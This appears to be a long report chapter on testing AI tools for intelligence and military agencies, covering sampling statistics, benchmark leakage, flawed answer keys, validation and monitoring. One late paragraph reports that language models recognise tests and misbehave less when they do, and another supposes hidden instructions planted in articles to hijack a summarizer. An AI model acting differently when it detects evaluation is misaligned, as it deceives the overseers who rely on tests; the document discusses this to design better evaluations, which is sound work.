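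Sometimes a developer has access to only part of a test. The research group Epoch AI keeps almost all of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, out of public view. But OpenAI paid for the collection, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* discloses that OpenAI has the problems and solutions for 28 of the 48 items in the hardest tier. Epoch holds back the other 20. Because of this disclosure, a reader can compare an OpenAI model's results on the two groups.

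### How much 190 out of 200 proves

Even a well-documented test set is a sample, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. A confidence interval expresses how much. One good method for proportions is the Wilson interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share correct, n is the number of items, and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. With 190 of 200 correct, p is 0.95 and the interval runs from about 91 to 97 percent. If testers repeated the test many times with new samples, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true accuracy. This assumes that they drew the items at random from the work the tool will do, that errors on different items are independent, and that the labels are correct.

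An agency can safely pass this tool if the pass mark is 90 percent. If the pass mark is 95 percent, the tool has reached it exactly, but its true accuracy could still be lower. A tool with a true accuracy of 93 percent would get 190 or more right about one time in six. An agency that wants the whole interval above 95 percent would have to require 197 correct out of 200. With 2,000 items it could require 1,920, or 96 percent, which a good tool is much more likely to achieve. A scorecard should therefore give a sample size with each pass mark and specify whether the score or the lower end of the interval has to reach it.

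The independence assumption often fails. Suppose the 200 sentences came from 20 summaries with 10 sentences each, and errors cluster because one confusing report causes errors throughout a summary. If the correlation between sentences in the same summary is 0.2, the effective sample size is 200 divided by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2, or 2.8. The 200 sentences then carry about as much information as 71 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 87 to 98 percent. The tool no longer clearly passes even a 90 percent threshold. Drawing one sentence from each of 200 summaries would avoid the problem, but the readers would have more reports to read.

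Repeating a test on the same items reduces the uncertainty that comes from a language model giving different answers on different runs, but it doesn't show how the model would perform on other reports. That requires a larger sample. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), writing for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommend statistical models that can separate variation between runs from variation between questions and estimate how difficult each question is. They tried the approach on results from 22 large language models on three well-known tests, and NIST reports that in many cases it quantified the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. A small agency may find the difficulty estimates most useful, because they show whether two tools differ on hard items or only on a few easy ones.

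### How many clean trials a rare failure needs

For some serious failures, a 5 percent error rate is too high. Suppose an agency wants the summarizer to reveal a protected name in fewer than 1 summary in 1,000, and testers find no such leak in n independent summaries. If the true leak rate were p, the chance of finding no leaks would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the leak rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

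To show a leak rate below 1 in 1,000, the testers need about 3,000 summaries without a leak. Testing 300 without a leak supports a limit of only 1 in 100. If one summary leaks, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so they would need about 4,700 summaries in all. They should decide in advance whether to allow for a leak, because testing until the result looks good makes the bound too low.

The requirement is also hard for suppliers to meet. A tool that leaks in 1 summary in 3,000 is three times better than the limit, but it completes 3,000 trials without a leak only about 37 percent of the time. Even a tool ten times better than the limit fails the test about one time in four.

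If a scorecard gives a 3 for "no failures in testing," a supplier can earn it most easily by testing very little. The scorecard should instead record the number of trials and the bound they support, such as "0 leaks in 600 summaries, so below 1 in 200." When it isn't feasible to run enough trials, the assessor should record the rate the test supports and mark the stricter requirement as unproven. The agency can then add a safeguard, such as a separate filter for protected names, and test that too.

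### When most alarms are false

Now suppose the agency buys a detector that searches incoming reports for signs of a planned attack. On the test set, it catches 95 percent of the reports that contain such signs (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 95 percent of the others (its specificity). In real traffic, 1 report in 1,000 contains them. Out of 100,000 reports, the expected results are:

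| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of an attack | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No signs | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, or 1.9 percent, are right. If the supplier had tested the detector on equal numbers of positive and negative reports, 95 percent of its alarms would have been right. Both figures are correct, but a buyer who sees only the supplier's figure would expect 5 in every 100 alarms to waste analysts' time, when about 98 will.

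A pass mark for overall accuracy makes matters worse, because a broken detector that never sounds an alarm is correct on about 99.9 percent of these reports and would beat the working one, which scores 95 percent. The scorecard needs separate pass marks for missed targets and false alarms, and it should state how many false alarms to expect at the rate of targets the desk actually sees.

For half of the alarms to be right at the same sensitivity, the detector could raise a false alarm on only about 1 in 1,000 harmless reports. By the 3/n rule, an agency needs at least 3,000 harmless test reports to show a rate that low, and a test set of mostly attack reports won't have that many.

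A detector can still be worth buying even if most of its alerts are false alarms. This one reduces 100,000 reports to about 5,000 and keeps 95 of the 100 that matter, which is a great help if the analysts have time to read 5,000. Most detectors also have an adjustable threshold, and a stricter setting produces fewer false alarms but more misses. Blasch and colleagues recommend the receiver operating characteristic curve, which shows this trade-off at every setting. The agency can use the curve to choose the setting that suits its staff, and should then enter the results for that setting on the scorecard.

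### Leaked questions

These calculations all assume that the tool wasn't trained on the answers. Language models learn from huge collections of text that often include public test questions and their solutions, so a high score may partly reflect memorization.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether models had seen a widely used set of 500 programming tasks during training. The tasks come from 12 public software projects, and in each one a model must fix a real problem that a programmer has already fixed. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, looking for details the three models could only have known from training. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task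 when given only the task's identification number. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the set and advised other developers to do the same.

The audit does not quantify how much leakage raised any score. An agency could estimate this for the summarizer by comparing its results on public reports from before and after the developer finished collecting training data. A large drop on the newer reports would suggest that the summarizer had memorized older ones, although newer reports can also be harder.

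Unpublished questions reduce the risk but don't remove it. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 research calculations from theoretical physicists. As far as the team knew, the answers were not publicly available. But some of the physicists had used AI tools to work out their solutions, so the team could not rule out that material had reached a developer. An analyst could create the same problem for an agency by pasting a test report into a commercial chatbot.

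### Wrong answer keys

Chandra and colleagues also found errors in their own answer key. They ran each AI system once on all 50 problems with web access and graded only the final numerical answers. They initially marked several answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as wrong, but when they consulted the physicists who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the human solutions. Each corrected solution matched Astra's. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50. No system solved the remaining problem, whose solution depended partly on a loose reading of the question.

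Without that check, a scorecard would have recorded the physicists' mistakes as the model's. As a system improves, mistakes in the answer key account for a larger share of its apparent errors.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found the same thing on a larger scale. Physics faculty and graduate researchers reviewed 308 apparent errors by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on six physics tests. They attributed 194 to a defective question or reference solution, 95 to a grader that rejected a correct answer, and only 19 to the model itself. In one case, the grading software gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key had √6P/18, which is equal to it. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts, the model's score rose from 47 to 79 percent after the reviewers removed flawed questions.

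The corrected scores cover fewer questions, 116 instead of 202 in that last case. On four of the six tests, the reviewers examined only questions that the model had failed on every attempt. They would have missed any question on which a wrong answer matched a wrong key, so the corrected scores may be slightly too high. An agency that reviews a key should check a random sample of passes as well as the failures. This matters a good deal for yes-or-no labels, because a tool and a tired reader can make the same mistake on a label much more easily than two physicists can arrive at the same wrong number.

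Choosing test questions because current models fail them raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate questions have wrong keys, and the models can answer 80 percent of the other 950. If the test's makers throw out every question the models get right, they keep 190 sound questions and all 50 flawed ones, so the error rate rises from 5 percent to 21 percent. Something like this may have happened with Humanity's Last Exam, which was designed so that leading models would fail. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the research organization FutureHouse used an AI agent and outside experts to check 321 of the exam's chemistry and biology questions, and found that peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted about 30 percent of the official answers. An agency runs the same risk if it builds its test from cases where the current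 tool was marked wrong.

Test makers also tend to underestimate how many errors their tests contain. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* gives the original estimate as 7 percent of problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the June 2026 update addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems.

An error in the program that produces a test's reference answers can make many of them wrong at once. One test of whether models follow written rules uses a program to calculate the correct tax in 300 cases, but the program left out an instruction not to let one amount fall below zero. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) restored the instruction, which changed 27 of the reference answers. A model that followed every rule could have scored at most 91 percent against the original answers.

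Suppose the summarizer gets 2 percent of the links wrong and the readers misjudge 3 percent. If these errors are independent, the test will show about 5 errors in 100 sentences, so the summarizer will almost certainly fail even though it meets the limit of 2 in 100. Before setting a pass mark, the agency should measure its readers' error rate on a sample that better-qualified people have checked. The agency cannot use an answer key that is wrong on 1 answer in 100 to show that a tool fails less than once in 1,000.

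### Tests that developers have learned to pass

Developers can fit a tool to a test without training on its answers. Suppose a supplier builds 20 versions of a tool, each with a true accuracy of 90 percent, runs them all on the same 200 items and submits the best. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of about 2 points. If the versions' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 94 percent on average. Real versions of one product make many of the same errors, so the gain would be smaller, but the supplier could still pass a 93 percent threshold without improving the tool. On new items, the selected version would probably score about 90 percent.

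A test can therefore stop being informative even while scores on it rise quickly. When OpenAI gave up on its first set of programming tasks, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on the successor's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. Coding models improved a great deal in that time, but nobody has measured how much of the rise came from fitting the test.

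The same audit estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. Some had tests so loose that an incomplete fix could pass. On that estimate, the sound tasks were worth only about 70 points, so a model that scored 80 percent got at least 10 or so points from broken tasks, which are poor measures of programming ability. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

An agency can limit the problem by scoring each supplier once, on items drawn after the supplier delivers the final version. The summarizer's test already works this way, because the testers take 500 sentences from the past month. If the agency allows a supplier several attempts, the scorecard should record how many the supplier made.

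### Questions that measure something else

A test can have correct answers, no leaks and a large sample, and still measure a different ability from the one in its title. Many of the programming tasks had this fault. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks from its first set that one of its models often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent. In about a third of the 138, the automatic checks required details that were missing from the task description. For example, one check required a function named "get_annotation," so a working solution that used another name failed. That task partly measured whether a model could guess or remember the name the original programmer had chosen.

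The people who built the set had already tried to keep out flawed tasks. In 2024, three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks to select the 500. Reviewers apparently find it easier to spot a flawed task once a strong model has failed it.

Mismatches between versions of the same question can have a similar effect. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* examined a set of mathematics problems written in both ordinary language and a formal language for proof software. The two versions did not match in more than half of the problems. After the researchers corrected the set, the best accuracy for the whole process of translating and proving rose from 40 to 70 percent.

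Chandra and colleagues conclude that the best systems can carry out concrete research calculations as well as world experts, but they distinguish this ability from choosing which problems are worth solving. A scorecard for the summarizer should have equally specific item names. "Links to supporting reports" is a good name for the item in the earlier example, because "Accuracy" would lead a commander to assume that the test also covered omissions.

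An agency can check a checklist item by asking how a bad tool could pass it. For example, a summarizer that copies the first sentence of every report would link each sentence to its source perfectly but be almost useless. If the agency can think of such a tool, the checklist needs another item that the tool would fail.

### NIST's evaluation platform

Few agencies have the staff to avoid all these faults on their own. NIST is building a shared service, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which grades models on data that their developers have not seen. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported its launch on 27 July 2026. Participation is voluntary. An organization can submit a model for testing, or a private data set with a task to receive measurements of leading models on it. In its road map, NIST (2026) plans to expand the service in four phases to hundreds of tasks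 and data sets, with a public leaderboard.

The platform started with three tests. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes the tasks, and NIST's *AITE Test Results* lists one model's scores:

| Test | What the model must decide | Trials | Score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | Whether a measurement image shows two dots, one dot or none | 641 | Mean squared error 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) |
| Human genome | Whether software identified a set of genetic variants correctly | 10,000 | Average error rate 0.561 (0.549 to 0.572) |
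| Public safety | Whether three video frames show an emergency | 3,000 | Detection cost 0.069 (0.031 to 0.104) |

Lower scores are better on all three. NIST identifies the model only as "Example Model 1," an open-source model released in fall 2025, and had posted no others by August 2026. These results mainly show that the platform works. They also show why a score needs a baseline. On the genome test, random guessing would give an average error rate of 0.5, so the example model did slightly worse than chance.

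The public safety test is well documented by the standard of the four items above. In its specification, NIST (2026) gives the date (April 2026) and size of the data, and explains that people watched and labeled the videos, which were scripted and mostly filmed at a distance. It doesn't mention how often the labelers disagreed or how many cases were hard. When there is an event, the testers give the model frames from the event's start, middle and end. A camera system in a real city would have to find those frames in hours of footage, so a good score would cover only part of the job.

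In the scoring formula for this test, NIST assumes that 1 percent of cases are real events and weights a false alarm 20 times as heavily as a miss. This is a strange choice for emergencies, and the two weights may be reversed. With the published values, the score is the miss rate plus 1,980 times the false alarm rate. A single false alarm in 3,000 trials would add at least 0.66, so a score of 0.069 is possible only if the model raised no false alarms and missed about 7 percent of the events. If the weights are swapped, the multiplier is about 5, and the same score could include a false alarm rate of up to 1.4 percent. Readers could tell which weights were used if NIST published both error counts next to the score.

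The interval may also be too narrow. NIST calculates it by bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the observed results. If the model raised no false alarms, no resample can contain one. But by the 3/n rule, 3,000 trials without a false alarm are still consistent with a false alarm rate as high as 1 in 1,000. Under the published formula, that rate would add about 2 to the score, compared with a total score of 1 for a system that never raised an alarm.

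None of the three tests covers written reports, though NIST intends to add language tasks. NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting results to carry over to new data and tasks. For an intelligence agency, submitting a data set is more promising than using the leaderboard. NIST protects submissions as controlled unclassified information, a category for sensitive but unclassified material, so an agency could submit unclassified reports but not classified ones.

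NIST does not expect shared tests to meet every need. In August 2026 it published a draft framework to help organizations build their own evaluations. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this approach with one-size-fits-all tests. An agency could use a shared test to eliminate weak products, then choose among the rest by testing them on its own reports. Those reports would still have to resemble the material the tool will process in the field.

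### Secret or public test sets

A secret test set, like AITE's, keeps developers from training on the questions and adversaries from studying them. The programming tasks show how quickly a public set can lose its value once developers collect training data from across the web.

But outsiders can't correct an answer key they can't see. Ansari and colleagues faced this problem with CritPt, a set of 70 advanced physics challenges whose reference answers are hidden. GPT-5.6-Sol had an official score of 32 percent. Ansari and colleagues worked out their own answers for 56 of the challenges and scored the model at 83 percent before changing the wording of any question. They attribute most of the gap to the way the test was graded. Tool use may explain some of the gap, because they let the model use software tools and Artificial Analysis, the testing company that published the official score, did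 not. But Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had no tools in either test, and its score rose from 18 to 55 percent after they had also repaired questions. CritPt's creators have since released a revised version.

Public access doesn't guarantee a correct answer key, as Humanity's Last Exam shows, but it lets people with no stake in the test find and prove the errors. When both the test and the method are secret, outsiders can't tell what a pass means. The Trump administration declined to release key documents about its voluntary framework for testing AI, despite a September agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

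Most national security tools are better tested with secret questions and a public method. The agency would publish the kind of source the questions come from, the labeling rules, the sample size, the scoring formula and a few sample questions. It would also pay cleared experts from outside the testing team to check the answer key, including the entries for a random sample of questions that tools were marked as getting right. A supplier that disputes a result could ask those experts to review particular questions, but would not see the questions. This costs more than a fully public or fully secret test, and the experts may come to share the testing team's assumptions.

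A test set also becomes less secret with use. Suppliers learn a little about the test from each score, and an agency that runs the test on a supplier's own servers gives that supplier the questions. The agency should therefore replace part of the set every year and, where classification allows, publish the retired items with their answers. Outsiders would then find the errors a year late, but in time to correct the labeling rules for the next set.

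## Testing the system under the conditions of its use

Even a secret test set with a correct answer key contains only what its makers thought to collect. In practice, analysts may use the summarizer in a hurry and on new kinds of reports, and an adversary may want it to fail. An agency can find out how the tool performs in these conditions only by trying it where people will use it. Such trials are slow and expensive, so it makes sense to run the cheaper tests first and stop if the tool fails them.

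### The order of the work

In their paper on certification, Blasch and colleagues describe four phases: idea, design, verification and validation. At each phase, the system may continue, go back for another try or stop.

In the idea phase, the developer has to show that the job needs AI. Blasch and colleagues think that interpreting a street scene, which can vary without limit, does need it, but that reading a traffic light, which has three states, may not. In the design phase, the developer chooses a method and tries it on the available data, and the first design typically fails. In the verification phase, testers check that the system performs as intended. How strict they need to be depends on whether someone can catch or undo a mistake. A guard can walk over and check a false alarm in a building, but a surgeon may be unable to undo an error. Validation then has to cover all the operating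 conditions users expect, including the sensors, the environment and the people. A system that passes these phases receives a certificate and a manual with its intended use and warnings.

An agency that buys a finished product joins this process late, but it still has to write down what it wants. For the summarizer, the work might go like this:

| Stage | What happens | What sends the tool back |
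|---|---|---|
| Specification | The desk states the use, the kinds of report and the limit of 2 wrong links in 100 sentences | Nobody can say how to measure a requirement |
| Verification | Testers count wrong links on reports whose contents they know | The count exceeds the limit |
| Validation | Analysts use the tool on incoming reports for six weeks, and reviewers compare their assessments with earlier ones | Analysts miss contradictions they used to find |
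| Monitoring | The desk checks a sample of summaries every week | Errors rise, or the reports no longer resemble those in the trial |

NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline of a future standard, notes that of the two middle stages, verification requires only the specification, while validation requires knowledge of the users, their work and its context. A supplier or laboratory can therefore verify the summarizer without consulting an analyst, but the agency has to take part in validating it. If a brochure describes a product as "validated," the buyer should ask which users took part.

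### A limit on distance

Blasch and colleagues illustrate their process with image fusion, which combines pictures from different cameras into one. A visible-light camera shows detail and an infrared camera shows heat, so the combined picture should make it easier for software to recognize a target. They compared several fusion methods on an existing database of target images taken at different distances. They discuss two methods in detail, a filter that smooths an image while keeping its edges and a neural network.

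Neither method was clearly better. The neural network's pictures had more contrast and fine detail, while the filter's pictures kept more of the information in the originals. At the first distance, the filter took 0.054 seconds and the network took 40.8 seconds. If those are times per image, a truck driving at 60 km/h would travel about 680 meters before the network finished. A score for picture quality would not measure this delay, though faster computers would shorten it.

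The quality measures also gave conflicting results on the effect of distance. Between the first and third distances, the filter's signal-to-noise score rose from 62.0 to 62.6, while its contrast score fell from 52.7 to 47.6. None of these measures counts how many targets the software recognized. Blasch and colleagues conclude that a method is difficult to certify when its measures are inconsistent and people's visual preferences are subjective.

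They instead compare the accuracy of fused images with that of visible-light images alone at different distances, and suggest certifying the fused version for distances under 4 km. They call the example notional and want a larger data set, so nobody should adopt the 4 km figure. But the form of the claim is useful because testing could prove it false. For example, a trial on a test range could disprove the claim that "the tool identifies at least 90 percent of vehicles correctly at up to 4 km." If the claim were only that "the tool is accurate," its supplier could dismiss almost any bad result by saying that the failures were unusual.

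Suppose testers show a recognition tool 400 vehicles in each of four distance bands, and the agency requires the lower end of the 95 percent interval to be at least 90 percent:

| Distance | Correct out of 400 | Share correct | Lower end of interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 km | 388 | 97% | 94.8% | Pass |
| 2 to 3 km | 380 | 95% | 92.4% | Pass |
| 3 to 4 km | 372 | 93% | 90.1% | Pass |
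| 4 to 5 km | 340 | 85% | 81.2% | Fail |

Over all 1,600 trials, the tool was right 92.5 percent of the time. A scorecard with only that figure would pass the tool, and a crew that usually works at 4.5 km would get wrong answers about one time in seven. If the scorecard lists the bands separately, the agency can approve the tool up to 4 km and warn crews not to rely on it beyond that. Even that approval is slightly generous, because the tool is probably less accurate at 3.9 km than the average for its band.

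Distance is also a proxy for the number of pixels that cover the target. With a camera whose pixels each cover 0.1 milliradians (10 centimeters at a distance of 1 km), a vehicle 6 meters long is 60 pixels wide at 1 km and 15 pixels wide at 4 km. A lens with twice the magnification would give the same 15 pixels at 8 km. The 4 km limit therefore applies only to one camera, and a unit that changes its camera needs a new limit. Recording the limit in pixels as well would help testers predict the new one, though haze and shimmering air get worse with distance whatever the lens.

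The combinations of operating conditions soon become too numerous to test. Four distances, three kinds of weather, three viewing angles, and day and night make 72 combinations, and 400 trials of each would take 28,800 images. Agencies rarely have that many pictures of enemy vehicles, especially in fog. They can test the combinations that matter most and exclude the rest from the approved use. A claim that covers only clear daylight is narrower, but a commander can tell when it applies.

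The agency might find that the summarizer meets the limit on wrong links for batches of up to 50 English reports, each up to 20 pages long, but fails with larger batches. The manual should state these conditions, and the software should warn an analyst who tries to load 200 reports.

### What a machine-checked proof can establish

Testers can try only some of the inputs a system might receive. For certain properties of ordinary software, a mathematical proof can cover every possible input. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem in which the Claude model proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. It also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Such proofs used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most software.

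The project built on fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of random or altered inputs and watch for crashes. A clean fuzz test shows only that none of the inputs tried caused a crash. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover every input under 64 MB at 239 points where the tests enter the libraries. The proofs address whether the program finishes normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They assume a mathematical model of a particular processor and operating system.

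A proof that a file reader has no memory errors would be valuable to an agency whose summarizer opens files from strangers. A hostile file can exploit such an error to take over a computer, and the proof rules out that attack as long as the real machine behaves like the modeled one. In *The proof is in the spec* (2026), Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, caution that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. They think AI has made proofs so much easier to produce that deciding what to prove is now the harder part.

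That difficulty is why a proof can't show that a learned model recognizes the right target. A mathematician can define a memory error exactly, for instance as a program reading outside the space reserved for it, but nobody can define exactly which arrangements of pixels show a missile launcher. An engineer who had such a definition could put it directly into the software and would not need to train a model on thousands of labeled pictures.

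Researchers can prove narrower properties of some neural networks. One is local robustness, which means that small changes to a given picture never change its label. If x is the picture and f(x) is the model's label for it, the property is:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in which no pixel differs from x by more than ε

Here ε is the largest change allowed, such as 2 steps of brightness out of 255. This rules out attacks that make tiny changes to many pixels, but it doesn't show that f(x) is correct. A model that labels a launcher a school bus satisfies the formula if it keeps that label after every allowed change, and so does a model that labels every image a school bus. For large models, NIST considers formal verification "not generally achievable" and expects evaluations to yield likelihoods instead of certainties.

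Developers can still apply proofs to the ordinary code around a model. They might prove that the program never shows an identification when the rangefinder reads more than 4 km, or never passes a target to a weapon without an operator's confirmation. These proofs would assume that the rangefinder is correct and that the operator has looked before confirming. A commander who sees a box marked "formally verified" may believe that the whole system has been proved correct, so a scorecard should instead state each proved property in a sentence, with its assumptions.

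### A new view of the same target

The limits from a trial hold only while conditions stay like those in the trial. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* made the best-known military example public in 2021, drawing on remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official.

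An experimental target recognition program did well under ideal conditions, with data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle. It then received data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right about 25 percent of the time on the new data but was "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time." He blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

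The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so nobody can tell from this account which change lowered the accuracy. Simpson's figures are also approximate, and the article doesn't include the number of images or the accuracy before the change. Military Times later described the result as accuracy "in real conditions," but the original account concerns a test. The test illustrates the problem well, but nobody should apply its figures to current systems.

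The false confidence was arguably worse than the errors. If the program reported 1,000 missiles with 90 percent confidence in each, an operator who trusted that figure would expect about 100 mistakes, but there would be about 750. If people checked only low-confidence results, they would see almost none of these mistakes.

The way many image classifiers calculate confidence helps to explain how this can happen. The model gives each possible label a raw score z, then converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100:

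confidence in label i = exp(zᵢ) / (sum of exp(z) over all labels)

If the raw scores are 4 for "missile," 1 for "truck" and 0 for "empty ground," the confidence in "missile" is 54.6 / (54.6 + 2.7 + 1), or about 94 percent. The calculation compares the labels with each other and does not measure whether the picture resembles anything in the training data. A model can still score one label well above the others when the view is unfamiliar.

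Engineers can adjust a tool's confidence scores so that it is right nine times in ten when it reports 90 percent confidence. But they do this on known data, and a new sensor can make the scores inaccurate again. An assessor who gives a tool a high grade on MAST's uncertainty item because it displays its confidence should therefore ask under what conditions anyone checked that confidence against the tool's results.

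More training data from more angles would help. The researcher and former Navy pilot Missy Cummings told Defense One that systems become brittle when their training data has too much of one view and too little of others. Makers of driverless cars can send out more cars to film pedestrians, but an air force can't easily photograph Chinese or Russian missiles from every side. Researchers therefore generate artificial pictures from real ones, but the artificial pictures may have the same gaps.

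Newer figures for Maven, a widely used Pentagon program that uses AI to find objects in imagery, show the same pattern. Maven correctly identified about 60 percent of objects overall but less than 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather, while human analysts correctly identified 84 percent overall. Military Times takes these figures from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. The software has changed since then, so current accuracy may be higher. As with easy and hard reports, the overall figure depends on the mix of conditions, so it would drop in a cloudy season even if the software stayed the same.

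### What a good test can miss

A change of sensor is at least easy to notice. Other changes can happen while the scorecard and everything on it look the same.

Adversaries look for the inputs a system handles worst, so average accuracy is a poor guide to how it will perform against them. Suppose an adversary hides instructions to the summarizer in published articles, and each attempt has a 2 percent chance of working. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is about 87 percent. A useful scorecard entry would record how many hours skilled attackers spent, what they knew about the system, and how many of their attempts succeeded. An entry that reads only "Tested against attacks: yes" could describe a few hours of testing by someone inexperienced. Blasch and colleagues suggest that combining several sensors might allow a certificate to cover some hostile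 conditions. For example, an inflatable launcher painted to fool a visible-light camera might look wrong in infrared, though its makers could add a heater to imitate a real launcher's heat.

Updates are a different problem because the buyer often asks for them. Kane and Chaudhry explain in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) that the Pentagon's January strategy requires it to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of release. The strategy also created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by law. The June presidential memorandum repeated the one-month target and named assurance as a priority, but it didn't say which office was responsible for it or direct any funding to it. Kane and Chaudhry agree that the Pentagon needed to remove many of the old barriers, but they argue that compressing the tests will defeat the purpose of adopting models quickly,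 because operators learn not to trust a model whose faults nobody has identified and stop using it.

A desk that has prepared its tests in advance can do a good deal of testing in 30 days. Readers could check 500 sentences from a new version of the summarizer in the first week. They should look at which links are wrong as well as how many. A new version with 8 wrong links instead of 10 may have fixed all the old errors and introduced 8 new ones in tables, which analysts had learned to trust. A six-week trial with users won't fit into a month, so the desk could give the new version to a few analysts first while the others keep the old one. Officials can also put an expiry date on an approval, so that nobody mistakes last year's result for a current one.

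A system can also work exactly as designed but rely on outdated information. The main example in public debate is the strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, though much about it remains in dispute. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports more than 170 deaths, mostly of students. It cites a New York Times report in which US officials said an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarizes a Los Angeles Times report that blamed technical failures, including an aging target database and a missed note that the building was a school.

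Critics claim that overreliance on AI led to targeting errors. The White House claimed that every target US forces struck in the first 38 days was legitimate. Outlook India reported in September 2026 that Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System US forces used in the campaign, said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. AI's part in this strike, if any, is therefore unsettled.

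Whatever the investigation finds, an accurate recognition system can still give a wrong result when it relies on an old database entry. The software may correctly match the building in the picture to the building in the file, while the file is wrong about who uses it. A system would earn credit on a scorecard's sourcing item for linking to the file. The item should also require the date when someone last confirmed the entry, the age of the oldest entry the system will accept, and an explanation of how the system handles notes attached to a record.

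People have less time to catch such errors when a tool speeds up their work. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* reports that an Army corps used the Maven Smart System to do work with 20 people that had taken 2,000 in 2003. If the number of targets stays the same, each person becomes responsible for 100 times as many. Kane and Chaudhry add that operators may defer too much to language models because their recommendations are articulate and include precise coordinates.

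The errors can be hard to see. In a 2025 Air Force experiment, AI proposed plans of attack faster than people could, but some contained mistakes that Breaking Defense (2025) described as subtle. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes a general's example of a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. An officer who knows the weapon would catch that with a few minutes to think. The trial therefore has to run at the pace of real work, with planted errors on days the users don't know about. If users have an hour per plan in the trial but would have 90 seconds in a war, the trial won't show whether they can catch errors at wartime speed.

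Language models can also behave differently when they recognize a test. Since 2025, developers and outside researchers have found that advanced models sometimes write in their reasoning that a situation looks artificial or is probably a test. In some experiments, models misbehaved less often after noting this. When researchers weakened the internal signals associated with recognizing a test, some models misbehaved more. The size of the effect varies between models and tests. A model may also recognize a test without writing about it.

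Whether a model can recognize a test matters most for items about conduct, such as whether an AI agent stays within its permissions. It matters less for counting wrong links, where a model has little to gain from doing better in a test, and hardly at all for a simple image classifier. Testers can make recognition harder by using real reports and the same software, accounts and instructions that analysts use. They can also add unannounced test cases to ordinary work and compare the results with those of the announced test. If the agent asks permission 99 times out of 100 in the announced test but 90 times out of 100 in ordinary work, the scorecard should report the lower figure.

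### Monitoring after deployment

Monitoring partly continues these comparisons, and can cover both the errors a system makes and the inputs it receives. Counting errors shows directly whether performance has changed, but somebody has to establish the right answers, which takes time. Checking the inputs is faster. If 2 percent of the pictures in a trial were taken from directly overhead and 40 percent of this week's were, the unit can restrict the tool before anyone has counted its errors. However, a change in inputs may be harmless, and a serious error can occur on ordinary inputs.

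Small weekly samples detect changes slowly. Suppose the summarizer normally gets 1.6 percent of its links wrong, and the desk checks 100 sentences a week and investigates if it finds 6 or more wrong links. False alarms will occur in less than 1 percent of weeks. But if the error rate triples, the check will have only about a one in three chance of catching it each week, so the fault will last about three weeks on average before anyone investigates. A desk that warns of attacks should check more sentences or set a lower threshold and accept more false alarms.

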